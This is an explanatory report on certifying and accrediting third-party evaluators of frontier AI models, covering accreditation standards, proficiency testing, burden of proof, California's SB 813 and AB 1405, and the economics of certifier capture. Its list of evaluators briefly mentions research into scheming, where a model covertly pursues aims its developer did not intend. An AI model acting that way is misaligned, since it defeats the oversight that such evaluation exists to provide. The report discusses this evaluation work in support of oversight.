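# Reliability of third-party AI evaluation laboratories and the burden of proof in certification

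## Testing, certification, accreditation and the burden of proof

In third-party certification, a body independent of both the maker and the buyer of a product formally states that the product meets a set of requirements. Toasters, toys and aircraft all go through some version of this process. A shopper cannot measure a toaster's insulation or interpret the reading, so the shopper has to rely on someone else's word, and the maker has the most money at stake. How far anyone should trust the certifier instead depends on who checks the certifier, who pays, and where the burden of proof lies, meaning which party loses if the evidence does not settle the question.

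Certification may soon extend to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document at the end of September 2026 that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The press calls both the AI companies and their outside testers "labs", so below, "laboratory" means the outside tester and "developer" means the company that builds the model.

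### From the maker's claim to the accreditation body

A toaster's maker designs it to a published safety standard. Among other requirements, the standard caps the current that may leak through the casing into a person's hand at, say, 0.75 milliamperes. By putting the toaster on sale as compliant, often with a signed declaration, the maker makes the broadest claim anyone will make about it, that every unit of that model stays under the cap.

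The maker then sends a few samples to a laboratory, which measures the leakage and writes a test report. In the report, the laboratory asserts only that these samples gave these readings when tested by this method on this date. It does not vouch for units the factory makes later or, if the maker picked the samples, for the units the maker did not pick.

A certifier uses test results from a few samples to judge the whole production run. It compares the test report with the standard, in many schemes also inspects the factory, and issues a certificate stating that the product as designed and made meets the standard. The maker may then usually put the certifier's mark on the box. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, cites the UL mark on a toaster (from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation)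 as the kind of signal that AI systems lack. The bodies that write standards generally don't do the certifying themselves. CEPA, a policy institute, points out that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) doesn't inspect companies or award certificates and leaves both to private certifiers.

An accreditation body examines laboratories and certifiers rather than products, and formally recognises each one as competent for a stated kind of work. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists separate standards for testing laboratories, inspection bodies and the various types of certifier, because the jobs differ even where one firm does several of them. The standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025.

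An accreditation certificate gives only limited assurance about a laboratory's results. In August 2026 the US standards agency NIST accredited iBeta Quality Assurance, a laboratory in Colorado, for biometrics testing until the end of September 2027. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) attests to "technical competence for a defined scope" and to a working quality management system, but it does not promise that any particular result is right. The scope can be very specific. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), which the American accreditor issued to an electrical laboratory near Barcelona, takes eight pages to list each test and its method. A laboratory can therefore be accredited for one measurement but not for another. UKAS, the British accreditor, warns of this in its *Certificate of Accreditation*, which describes the attached schedule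 as essential, notes that UKAS may revise it, and makes the accreditation depend on continuing conformity.

Accreditation bodies are vouched for mostly by other accreditation bodies. They evaluate one another against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement. According to UKAS's *Testing Laboratories* (2022), signatory countries should then accept reports from each other's accredited laboratories as technically equivalent to their own. A single umbrella organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has overseen the system since January 2026, according to TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals. Some accreditation bodies also have state backing. The British government, for example, appointed UKAS as the country's sole national accreditation body under regulations of 2009.

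### False pass and false fail

A certifier makes a mistake if it certifies a toaster that does not meet the standard (a false pass) or refuses one that does (a false fail).

A false pass harms the person who gets the shock and the competitors who spent money on proper insulation. The damage can also spread to other firms that did nothing wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside audits of AI developers, cites the 2008 Chinese milk scandal as a failure that bred distrust across companies. A false fail first hurts the maker, who loses sales and pays for a redesign the toaster did not need. Buyers lose too, though they seldom know it. With a medicine, the loss can be grave, since some patients go without a drug that would have helped them.

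False passes are easier to notice than wrongful refusals. A false pass may cause a fire with an identifiable victim, but nobody sees what a refused product would have done. A certifier that fears blame will therefore lean towards refusal, while one that depends on makers' fees has a reason to lean towards approval. For any given test, a stricter cut-off lets through fewer bad products but also turns away more good ones. Only a better test reduces both errors at once, and better tests cost money.

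How much a certificate is worth to a buyer depends on the share of submitted designs that are unsafe, as well as on the laboratory's error rates. Suppose makers submit 1,000 toaster designs, 100 of them unsafe, to a laboratory that passes one unsafe design in ten and fails one safe design in twenty. It passes 10 unsafe designs and 855 safe ones, so about one certificate in 87 is wrong. If 500 of the designs were unsafe, the same laboratory would pass 50 unsafe designs and 475 safe ones, and about one certificate in ten or eleven would be wrong. A scheme known for leniency could move from the first case towards the second, even with unchanged error rates, because makers of poor toasters would seek it out.

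### The burden of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties, which are often confused. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to make a claim worth deciding. If a toaster's owner sues over a kitchen fire but brings neither the toaster nor an investigator's opinion, the owner loses at once and the maker need not answer. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the case, and it matters when both sides have brought evidence and the judge still cannot choose. If the owner's expert blames the heating element, the maker's expert blames a tea towel, and the judge finds them equally believable, the owner loses because it was the owner who had to persuade the judge.

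The standard of proof is how convinced a judge must be. In an ordinary civil case in England or the United States, a claim must be more likely true than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally decline to express as a percentage. Certifiers also apply a standard of proof, though they rarely call it that. A rule that three samples must all pass is one example, and it can be a weak standard. If one in five toasters is faulty, three picked at random will all be sound about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

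A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from some fact unless the other side disproves it. Suppose the law requires a maker to prove that its toaster complies, but treats a certificate as proof until a market inspector shows otherwise. Once the maker produces the certificate, the inspector has to produce contrary readings. Legal systems differ on how much of the burden of proof shifts to the inspector. In American federal civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence ordinarily shifts only the burden of producing evidence. Under such a rule, if the inspector produced contrary readings, the maker would still have to persuade the judge that the toaster complies. Under a stronger presumption, the inspector would have to persuade the judge that it doesn't.

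The question of who bears the burden of proof comes up at three points in a product's life, and the answer can differ each time.

The burden of proof determines what happens when a study is missing. The maker of a medicine must satisfy a regulator before selling it, so a gap in the evidence keeps the drug off the market. Brundage and colleagues recall that such approval became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. Many household goods go on sale on the maker's own responsibility, and an authority that wants them withdrawn has to show what is wrong with them, so a gap in the evidence has no consequence for the maker until somebody gets hurt. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA held that companies releasing AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed. It thought compulsory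 certification for every AI system impractical, and it reported the worry that licensing would protect the companies already in the market.

When a result is doubtful, the burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose the laboratory measures a leakage of 0.72 milliamperes with an instrument accurate to within 0.05. The true figure may be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.77, so it could be above or below the cap. The same toaster fails if the maker must prove compliance and passes if the authority must prove a breach.

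When someone sues over harm from a product, the injured person usually bears the burden of proof, even though the manufacturer holds the design files and test reports. A manufacturer might therefore have to prove to a certifier that its product is safe, while a customer later burnt by that product has to prove in court that it was dangerous. The certificate then becomes evidence in the case.

### Who assesses frontier models today

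The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate by Fathom's chief executive reported by NPR. METR, a nonprofit, tests, among other things, how well models can do AI research on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from the developers' industry body, names both. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such evaluators. Irregular, a security company, evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then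 fixed. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims for AI still rest entirely on tests by developers or vendors they choose. This is a slight overstatement, given the government testing, but as of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, taking part was voluntary and most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user. Some developers have since promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out terms for that.

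These bodies produce assessments, which are closer to a laboratory's test report than to a certifier's certificate. Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for them: an outsider may check the developer's own tests, study the same question by other methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. Each use produces findings, and the developer then decides whether to release the model. A certificate also requires criteria fixed in advance. NTIA adopts a definition of certification in which an independent body, after an evaluation, states that a system has met "some pre-established criteria". For frontier models those criteria are mostly missing. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that no hard standards yet define sufficient testing. The models also keep changing. A toaster's design stays the same once the factory has tooled up for it, but developers update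 their models so often that, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Accreditation for frontier safety testing

As of 7 October 2026, no accreditation body is known to accredit laboratories for testing the safety of frontier models. The evidence is strongest for the United States. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a large American accreditor, describes AI accreditation for certifiers of management systems and certifiers of people but does not mention testing laboratories. A national body elsewhere, such as in Singapore or South Korea, could have opened a scheme that drew little notice.

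Some existing schemes could be mistaken for accreditation in frontier AI safety testing. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what they write down. BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that UKAS had accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies against it, and CEPA reports that AWS, Google and Microsoft hold such certificates for parts of their business. A company can earn one without anybody testing whether a particular model will help a user build a weapon. In June 2026 ANAB (2026) accredited an inspection laboratory for the safety of "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the world, which it expressly contrasted with generative systems. The laboratory belongs to NVIDIA and inspects products that other companies build on NVIDIA's own safety platform, so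 its independence from the supplier is open to question. Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited* notes that CREST, a trade body for cybersecurity firms, released an accreditation for the security testing of AI in August 2026. This accreditation covers security but leaves out most other parts of frontier safety.

A government can also endorse an evaluator without accrediting it. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in February 2025 the institute, which has since become CAISI, chose the data company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The two were to write the test criteria together. No separate body checked Scale AI's competence against a published standard as part of the selection.

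There are many proposals to fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors with tiers and specialities, and the Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. California has gone furthest in law. Its governor signed two acts in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Fathom found that, for now, a company that wants its AI system tested tends to contact one of a few well-known evaluators and has little means of telling from outside whether they can do the work.

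## Accrediting a laboratory: what is checked and what that shows

In most industries, customers who cannot judge a laboratory themselves check whether it is accredited. Assessors use ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies, and ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers.

### From application to suspension

The laboratory first lists the tests it wants accredited, which make up its scope. The toaster laboratory's scope might include measuring leakage currents of 0.1 to 5 milliamperes in household heating appliances by a named published method. Assessors examine only the listed tests, so a laboratory that wants an easy assessment can propose a short list.

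For every entry, the laboratory has to show that its method works. A laboratory using a published method only has to verify it, by showing that its own staff achieve the accuracy the method should deliver. If the laboratory invented or altered the method, it must validate it by collecting evidence that the method measures what the customer needs to know. For example, it might measure a circuit with a known leakage, change the humidity of the room to see whether the reading changes, or test the same toaster with a different method. The assessors have to judge how much evidence is enough based on what the customer will use the result for, because ISO/IEC 17025 does not specify an amount.

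The laboratory's instruments also need traceability, a chain of calibrations that leads back to a national or international standard. A calibration laboratory might calibrate the ammeter against a better one, which the national measurement institute had calibrated. Each link adds some uncertainty, and the laboratory has to estimate the total. Because of these chains, 0.75 milliamperes means the same thing in Colorado as in Barcelona. Where no chain to a physical unit is possible, ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory rely on an agreed reference material or a clearly described method that the parties accept.

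The impartiality rules for laboratories, in ISO/IEC 17025, are looser than those for product certifiers, in ISO/IEC 17065. A laboratory must identify risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them, but it may belong to the manufacturer, and in-house laboratories can be accredited. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into types by how separate they are from the firms that make or use what they inspect. A product certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies or act as a consultant to its clients, and the person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. An AI evaluator that helped a developer build its safeguards and then tested them would break the rules for certifiers, but it might satisfy the rules for laboratories if the assessors accepted its precautions.

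The assessors then visit the laboratory, where they interview staff, trace old reports back to the raw readings, and watch a technician carry out a test from the scope, which accreditors call witnessing. The laboratory has to correct any faults they find, and somebody at the accreditation body who took no part in the assessment decides whether to grant accreditation. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, the accreditor has to reassess the whole scope at least every five years and a sample of it at least every two. If a surveillance visit or a complaint reveals serious faults, the accreditor can suspend the accreditation, remove tests from its scope or withdraw it entirely.

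All this is good evidence that a laboratory knows how to do a test properly, but weaker evidence that it does so routinely, because the technician knows that the assessor is watching and two years may pass before the next visit.

### Proficiency tests

ISO/IEC 17025 therefore also calls for laboratories to compare their results with one another's, where suitable comparisons exist. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends many laboratories the same sample, or samples as alike as possible. It then scores each laboratory against the right value, which it either knew beforehand or worked out from the laboratories' results.

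The z score sets a laboratory's error against the spread that the organiser considers acceptable:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser allows. By convention, a z score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action, and anything in between is a warning. If the test toaster leaks 0.50 milliamperes and the organiser allows a standard deviation of 0.02, a laboratory that reports 0.55 has a z score of 2.5. This is a warning, and the laboratory should look for the cause.

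The z score takes no account of how accurate the laboratory claimed to be. The En number does:

En = (x − X) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

The two U terms are the expanded uncertainties of the laboratory's result and the reference value. Each is a margin wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. A result passes if En is between −1 and 1.

Suppose a laboratory tests a frontier model on a set of hacking tasks and reports a 62% success rate with an expanded uncertainty of 8 percentage points. The reference value for the same model and tasks is 48%, with an uncertainty of 6 points. The gap is 14 points and the combined uncertainty is √(64 + 36) = 10 points, so En is 14/10 = 1.4. The laboratory fails because the gap is larger than the combined uncertainty.

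The laboratory's mistake may be in its stated uncertainty rather than in the 62%. When a model attempts some 150 independent tasks and succeeds at 62% of them, chance alone produces an expanded uncertainty of about 8 points. If the laboratory counted only chance, it left out other things that affect a score, such as the software through which the model uses tools, the number of attempts it gets and the exact version that the developer supplied. A laboratory can also pass by stating a larger uncertainty. At 13 points, the same 62% would have given an En of 0.98, so an organiser who uses En numbers has to cap the uncertainty that a laboratory may claim. The same result would also give a satisfactory z score, 1.4, if the organiser allowed a standard deviation of 10 points.

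Unlike a toaster's leakage, which has one true value under given conditions, a model's success rate at hacking depends on how skilfully the tester uses it. A regulator worried about misuse wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of the model, and the laboratory that reported 62% may have found an ability that the reference team missed. An organiser that prescribed every detail of the procedure would learn only whether laboratories can follow instructions. If it let them choose their own methods, it would have to treat the reference result as a minimum and investigate high results before calling them errors.

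### How often accredited laboratories are wrong

Little public data exists on the errors of accredited laboratories. Some of the most complete data comes from forensic science, where it matters in court. Firearms examiners, for example, compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope. They report that the same gun fired both (an identification), that different guns did (an elimination), or that the comparison is inconclusive.

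Forensic examiners usually do very well on the commercial proficiency tests that help their laboratories keep accreditation. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, put the usual error rate on firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services, a major supplier, at 1% or less. They doubt the figure applies to casework. The supplier generally designs its tests to be fairly easy for a competent examiner, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Examiners also know they are taking a test and may take more care than usual.

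In 2023 the same supplier sent out a much harder test, in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun under suspicion. Excluding one bullet from an obviously different type of gun, examiners gave 840 answers and wrongly declared a match in 161, or 19%. Almost half the answers were inconclusive, and the supplier scored these as correct because "inconclusive" was the most common response. Excluding them raises the error rate above a third. The 19% is also an imperfect measure of skill, because some examiners assumed that a test had to contain a match, and one laboratory that bought two sets found the bullets clearly marked in one and poorly marked in the other.

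The Houston Forensic Science Center, which is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, tests its staff without telling them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme that runs in six sections, including toxicology and fingerprints, in addition to the yearly declared tests. Staff from a separate quality division make up cases and add them to the ordinary workload. For firearms cases, they copy the police department's packaging and mark the bullets in ultraviolet ink, which the examiner cannot see, so that they can tell afterwards which gun fired which bullet.

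Between December 2015 and June 2021, Houston's firearms examiners reported on 51 such cases. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, found no false identifications or false eliminations. But of the 529 comparisons with a definite right answer, the examiners called 225 (42.5%) inconclusive. The paper gives 40.3% because its total includes 29 items unfit for comparison. The quality staff had deliberately chosen some poor samples, so many of these answers were probably justified. When different guns had fired the two items, 74% of the 143 answers were inconclusive, leaving only 37 definite ones. With no errors in 37 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%.

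How undecided answers are counted can also change a published error rate. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected to how a study of handwriting examiners counted them. The examiners made 114 false matches, which was 3.1% of all their answers on non-matching samples but 3.6% of their definite answers on those samples. An AI laboratory that may report "no conclusion" should have to publish how often it does so.

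None of these studies compares accredited laboratories with unaccredited ones, so they cannot show how many errors accreditation prevents. They do show that accredited laboratories can still make basic mistakes. After the 2023 test, an examiner at an accredited laboratory said they had guessed because they believed the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers. Having a colleague check the work is less useful if the colleague already knows the first examiner's conclusion. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion.

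An accreditor would find it harder to disguise a test of an AI evaluation laboratory. Evaluators know which developer hired them, so the developer would have to take part, perhaps by training a fault into a model on purpose and submitting it as its next release.

### Accreditation without a reference sample

For most questions about frontier safety, nobody can supply a sample with a known answer. No model has an agreed, exact level of hacking ability, and no calibration chain links a score on test tasks to harm in the world. Accreditation would still be possible, because ISO/IEC 17025 permits new methods and several kinds of validation. Assessors could check that the laboratory records which model version it tested, gets similar results when it repeats a test, knows which settings change the score, employs people who understand the subject and keeps the developer from editing its conclusions.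 These checks would catch careless work, but they would not establish that the laboratory's test predicts anything about danger.

The wording of the scope therefore matters. An accreditor could honestly recognise a laboratory for running a named version of a named set of tasks, with fixed software and a fixed number of attempts, but not, at present, for determining whether a model is safe. The narrow scope is of limited use to a regulator, however. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw many conclusions from results about settings other than those tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that the sources of variation multiply as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several interacting agents. Even a single model can answer the same question differently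 on different runs, which is why Fathom argues for repeated and continuing evaluation.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels as a partial remedy. The levels would show how far an audit relied on the developer's own information. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and regard the top two as not yet feasible. An accreditor could include the level in a laboratory's scope of accreditation, so that a buyer would at least know what the laboratory had accepted from the developer without checking.

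ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a programme in which developers submit models to NIST, which tests them all on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the results. NIST keeps the data out of the models' training. This resembles the use of a reference sample, but it compares models using a single tester. A proficiency test would have many laboratories test the same model.

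Government institutes have tried joint testing through a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network dates from November 2024 and includes nine countries and the European Union. At its launch, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that each institute could run itself, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later joint exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The exercises were meant to bring the institutes' methods closer together, not to grade the institutes, so they are closer to developing a proficiency test than to running one.

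The members have not yet settled some basic matters. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that participants in one discussion left open how much evaluators should disclose and how flexible a report template should be. The Canadian institute has since argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for material such as data on biological or chemical hazards. These questions affect the scores above because nobody can compute an En number for two institutes unless both publish an uncertainty and mean the same thing by it.

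### The rules now being written for AI evaluators

While evaluation methods remain unsettled, evaluators and lawmakers have started with rules for evaluators' conduct. The AI Evaluator Forum has issued a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, sharply criticizes its rules on conflicts of interest. He objects that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is lenient on family ties and on donors with stakes in AI companies. His example is an evaluator whose sister co-founded the developer and offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. He also objects that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor of the assessed company owns it, but does not expressly bar a competitor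 from controlling the evaluator. Better drafting could close most of these gaps, but it could do much less about his complaint that an evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published somewhat firmer terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. It wants evaluators not to be owned or governed by frontier developers, do other significant business with them or receive any reward that depends on the findings. It also asks developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. That would let outsiders make a rough version of the comparison that proficiency tests provide in other fields.

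SB 813, one of two acts California passed in September 2026, creates a voluntary title, independent verification organization (IVO), which the state's Government Operations Agency will award to auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the agency to consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable metrics, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the party it assesses. Applicants must also submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. Once designated, an IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding.

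The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These must cover departures from appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. A wrong result is not a ground in itself, though repeated wrong results would presumably count against competence. The act does not mention witnessed tests, surveillance visits or proficiency tests, but the agency could still add them because the act requires it to align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable.

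From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish seems to qualify. A laboratory that tests a model's hacking skill at the developer's request, for reasons unrelated to state law, may well not be covered.

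Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must name the accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. The agency publishes this information, but the act does not require anyone to verify it. The rules for each audit are stricter. The report must state what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Auditors may not review their own work. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with the audited company that involved material responsibility for the subject of the audit, and nobody may seek or negotiate a job with that company while working on the audit. AB 1405 therefore has rules on recent employment and pending job offers, which Bak-Coleman finds missing from AEF-1. An earlier version of the bill also barred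 auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit.

The agency can investigate reports of misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants who meet their profession's standards are exempt from some of these requirements, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

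AB 1405 allowed until 1 January 2029 for the registry to open, but the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which the governor signed on 18 September 2026, brings the date forward to 1 December 2027. A law firm's summary on Mondaq also gives 1 May 2027 in one place, but in the order that is the deadline for the IVO criteria. The order does not change the date from which unregistered audits become unlawful.

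### Whether credentials are premature

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813, arguing that AI auditing is too immature for a state credential. It said the state would favour particular methods before anyone knows which ones work. It also objected that applicants do not need minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of their methods, although customers and courts would treat the credential as a mark of quality. Late amendments had already removed a commission that was to write the standards for assessing AI systems, so California will designate expert assessors before it has decided which standards they should apply.

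The Alliance's members have an obvious interest in fewer audits, but their complaint about qualifications is sound. Their remedy is less convincing, because they want California to rely on established national and international accreditation, and no accreditation body is yet known to offer any for frontier safety testing. A state could wait a long time for one that does, since accreditors need validated methods and laboratories have little reason to pay for validation that nobody requires.

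The reply to the charge that certification is premature is that people learn which methods work by running a scheme. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes Anthropic's position from 2024. Anthropic conceded that nobody yet knew what standards would be appropriate and argued that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime and generate evidence". By June 2026 its chief executive was calling for compulsory testing by qualified third parties.

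This is a good argument for a scheme that generates evidence, but SB 813 as written may generate little. IVOs must describe their methods in their annual reports but need not report how often those methods give the wrong answer. The agency could fix this in the criteria due by 1 May 2027 by requiring every IVO to test the same model each year and publish its result with the uncertainty. Some IVOs would not be told that the test was a check.

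## Choosing, paying and rechecking the laboratory

An accredited laboratory may know how to measure a toaster's leakage current accurately and still have a reason to report a lower figure, because the maker usually chooses the laboratory, pays its bill and can take next year's work elsewhere. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor.

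### How the maker's choice can bias the result

The simplest pressure on a laboratory is the need for repeat business. A maker that launches ten toaster models a year pays the laboratory ten fees, and may take all ten models to a competitor if one fails. To keep such a client without falsifying anything, the laboratory can repeat a measurement until the result improves, or settle each doubtful reading in the maker's favour.

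Shopping among laboratories can get unsafe products certified even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose each laboratory passes one unsafe design in ten by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. A maker who can try three laboratories and show the certifier only the best report has a 27% chance of getting an unsafe design certified (1 − 0.9³). With five laboratories, the chance is 41%.

A tester may also favour the client without noticing. In 2013 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues published an experiment in which they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Because the researchers also assigned the sides, neither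 the cases nor the experts' choice of side can explain the gap. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from loyalty and how much from the hope of more work from the same lawyers. A court can hear an expert from the other side, but a certifier often sees only the report that the maker paid for.

### What economic theory predicts

A certifier that never lies may still tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed a certifier that learns a product's quality and chooses how much to reveal. In a range of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether the product meets a minimum standard.

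In a simplified example, products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, evenly spread, and only the makers know what each one is worth. The certifier gives the same plain certificate to every maker who pays. Buyers offer $50, the average, for a certified product and assume that an uncertified one is worthless, because everyone else has bought a certificate. Each maker will therefore pay up to $50 for a certificate that gives buyers no information about its product's worth. If the certifier published each product's exact worth instead, makers of poor products would stay away and the certifier would earn at most $12.50 per product on average. When some products are harmful, the certifier has to refuse those, since they would lower the price of all the others, so its certificate shows only that a product is not harmful.

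According to *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on labels, real certifiers that award a pass or fail, such as Underwriters Laboratories, also typically keep the exact test results confidential. They may have better reasons than those Lizzeri describes, such as protecting trade secrets or sparing shoppers a table of figures. A regulator who wants the exact results should ask for them when the scheme is set up.

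A certifier can also take bribes. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) examines when fear of losing its reputation would stop a certifier from doing so. The model uses the same spread of products, with one new maker arriving each period. Suppose the certifier charges $25 to reveal exact quality and testing costs it nothing. Makers of products worth more than $50 buy certification, and the rest sell uncertified for $25, the average value of the lower half. Half the makers pay the $25 fee, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per period.

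The maker of a poor product would now like a false certificate of top quality. With it the product sells for $100 and without it for $25, so the maker would pay a bribe of up to $75. In the model, buyers discover a product's true quality after using it and never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future fees are worth at least $75 to it today, which is six periods' earnings. In general, with quality running from 0 to 1, the condition is:

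δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

The left side is the value of future fees and the right side is the largest bribe. The fee is p, the cost of a test is c, and δ is the value to the certifier now of a dollar received next period. λ is the share of the bribe that benefits the certifier, which falls below 1 when the bribe has to take an awkward form such as a consulting contract.

If two certifiers split this market evenly at the same fee, each would need twelve periods' worth of earnings to resist the bribe. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly and needs high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge. In the example above, the effect on fees is small, since honesty is easiest to sustain at a fee of about $29.

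The calculation assumes that buyers always discover false certificates. If they discovered only one in ten, the future fees would have to be worth $750 rather than $75. Strausz thinks certifiers are seldom captured, though he mentions a German laboratory whose 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease led the government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in 2002. But known cases would also be rare if most false certificates went unnoticed. That is a real possibility for frontier models, because misuse that a laboratory failed to foresee may take years to happen or leave no trace of which model helped.

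Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled how bond issuers shop among credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by their risk of default. The issuer asks an agency for a rating, sees what the agency proposes, and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors allow for this, but others take ratings at face value. Under a broad range of conditions, two agencies serve the market worse than one. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to find a flattering one. Agencies inflate ratings more when investors are more trusting, when failures are less likely to damage the agencies' reputation, and when the issuer brings them more business.

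Lizzeri, by contrast, found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. The results differ mainly because of their assumptions. Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule and keep to it, and his buyers draw the right conclusion when a product has no certificate. In the ratings model, agencies can distort their findings, and some investors never ask about unpublished ratings. Competition between laboratories is therefore much safer if buyers can see the results the maker disliked.

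Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that the market learns more when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do, because a seller's decision to seek a certificate is itself a sign of quality. This supports letting makers apply and pay, but not letting them choose who tests them.

### Evidence from garages and cannabis laboratories

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed some 28 million computerised tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at the time, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. But they could hope for repair work from satisfied customers, which was worth far more than the test fee. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

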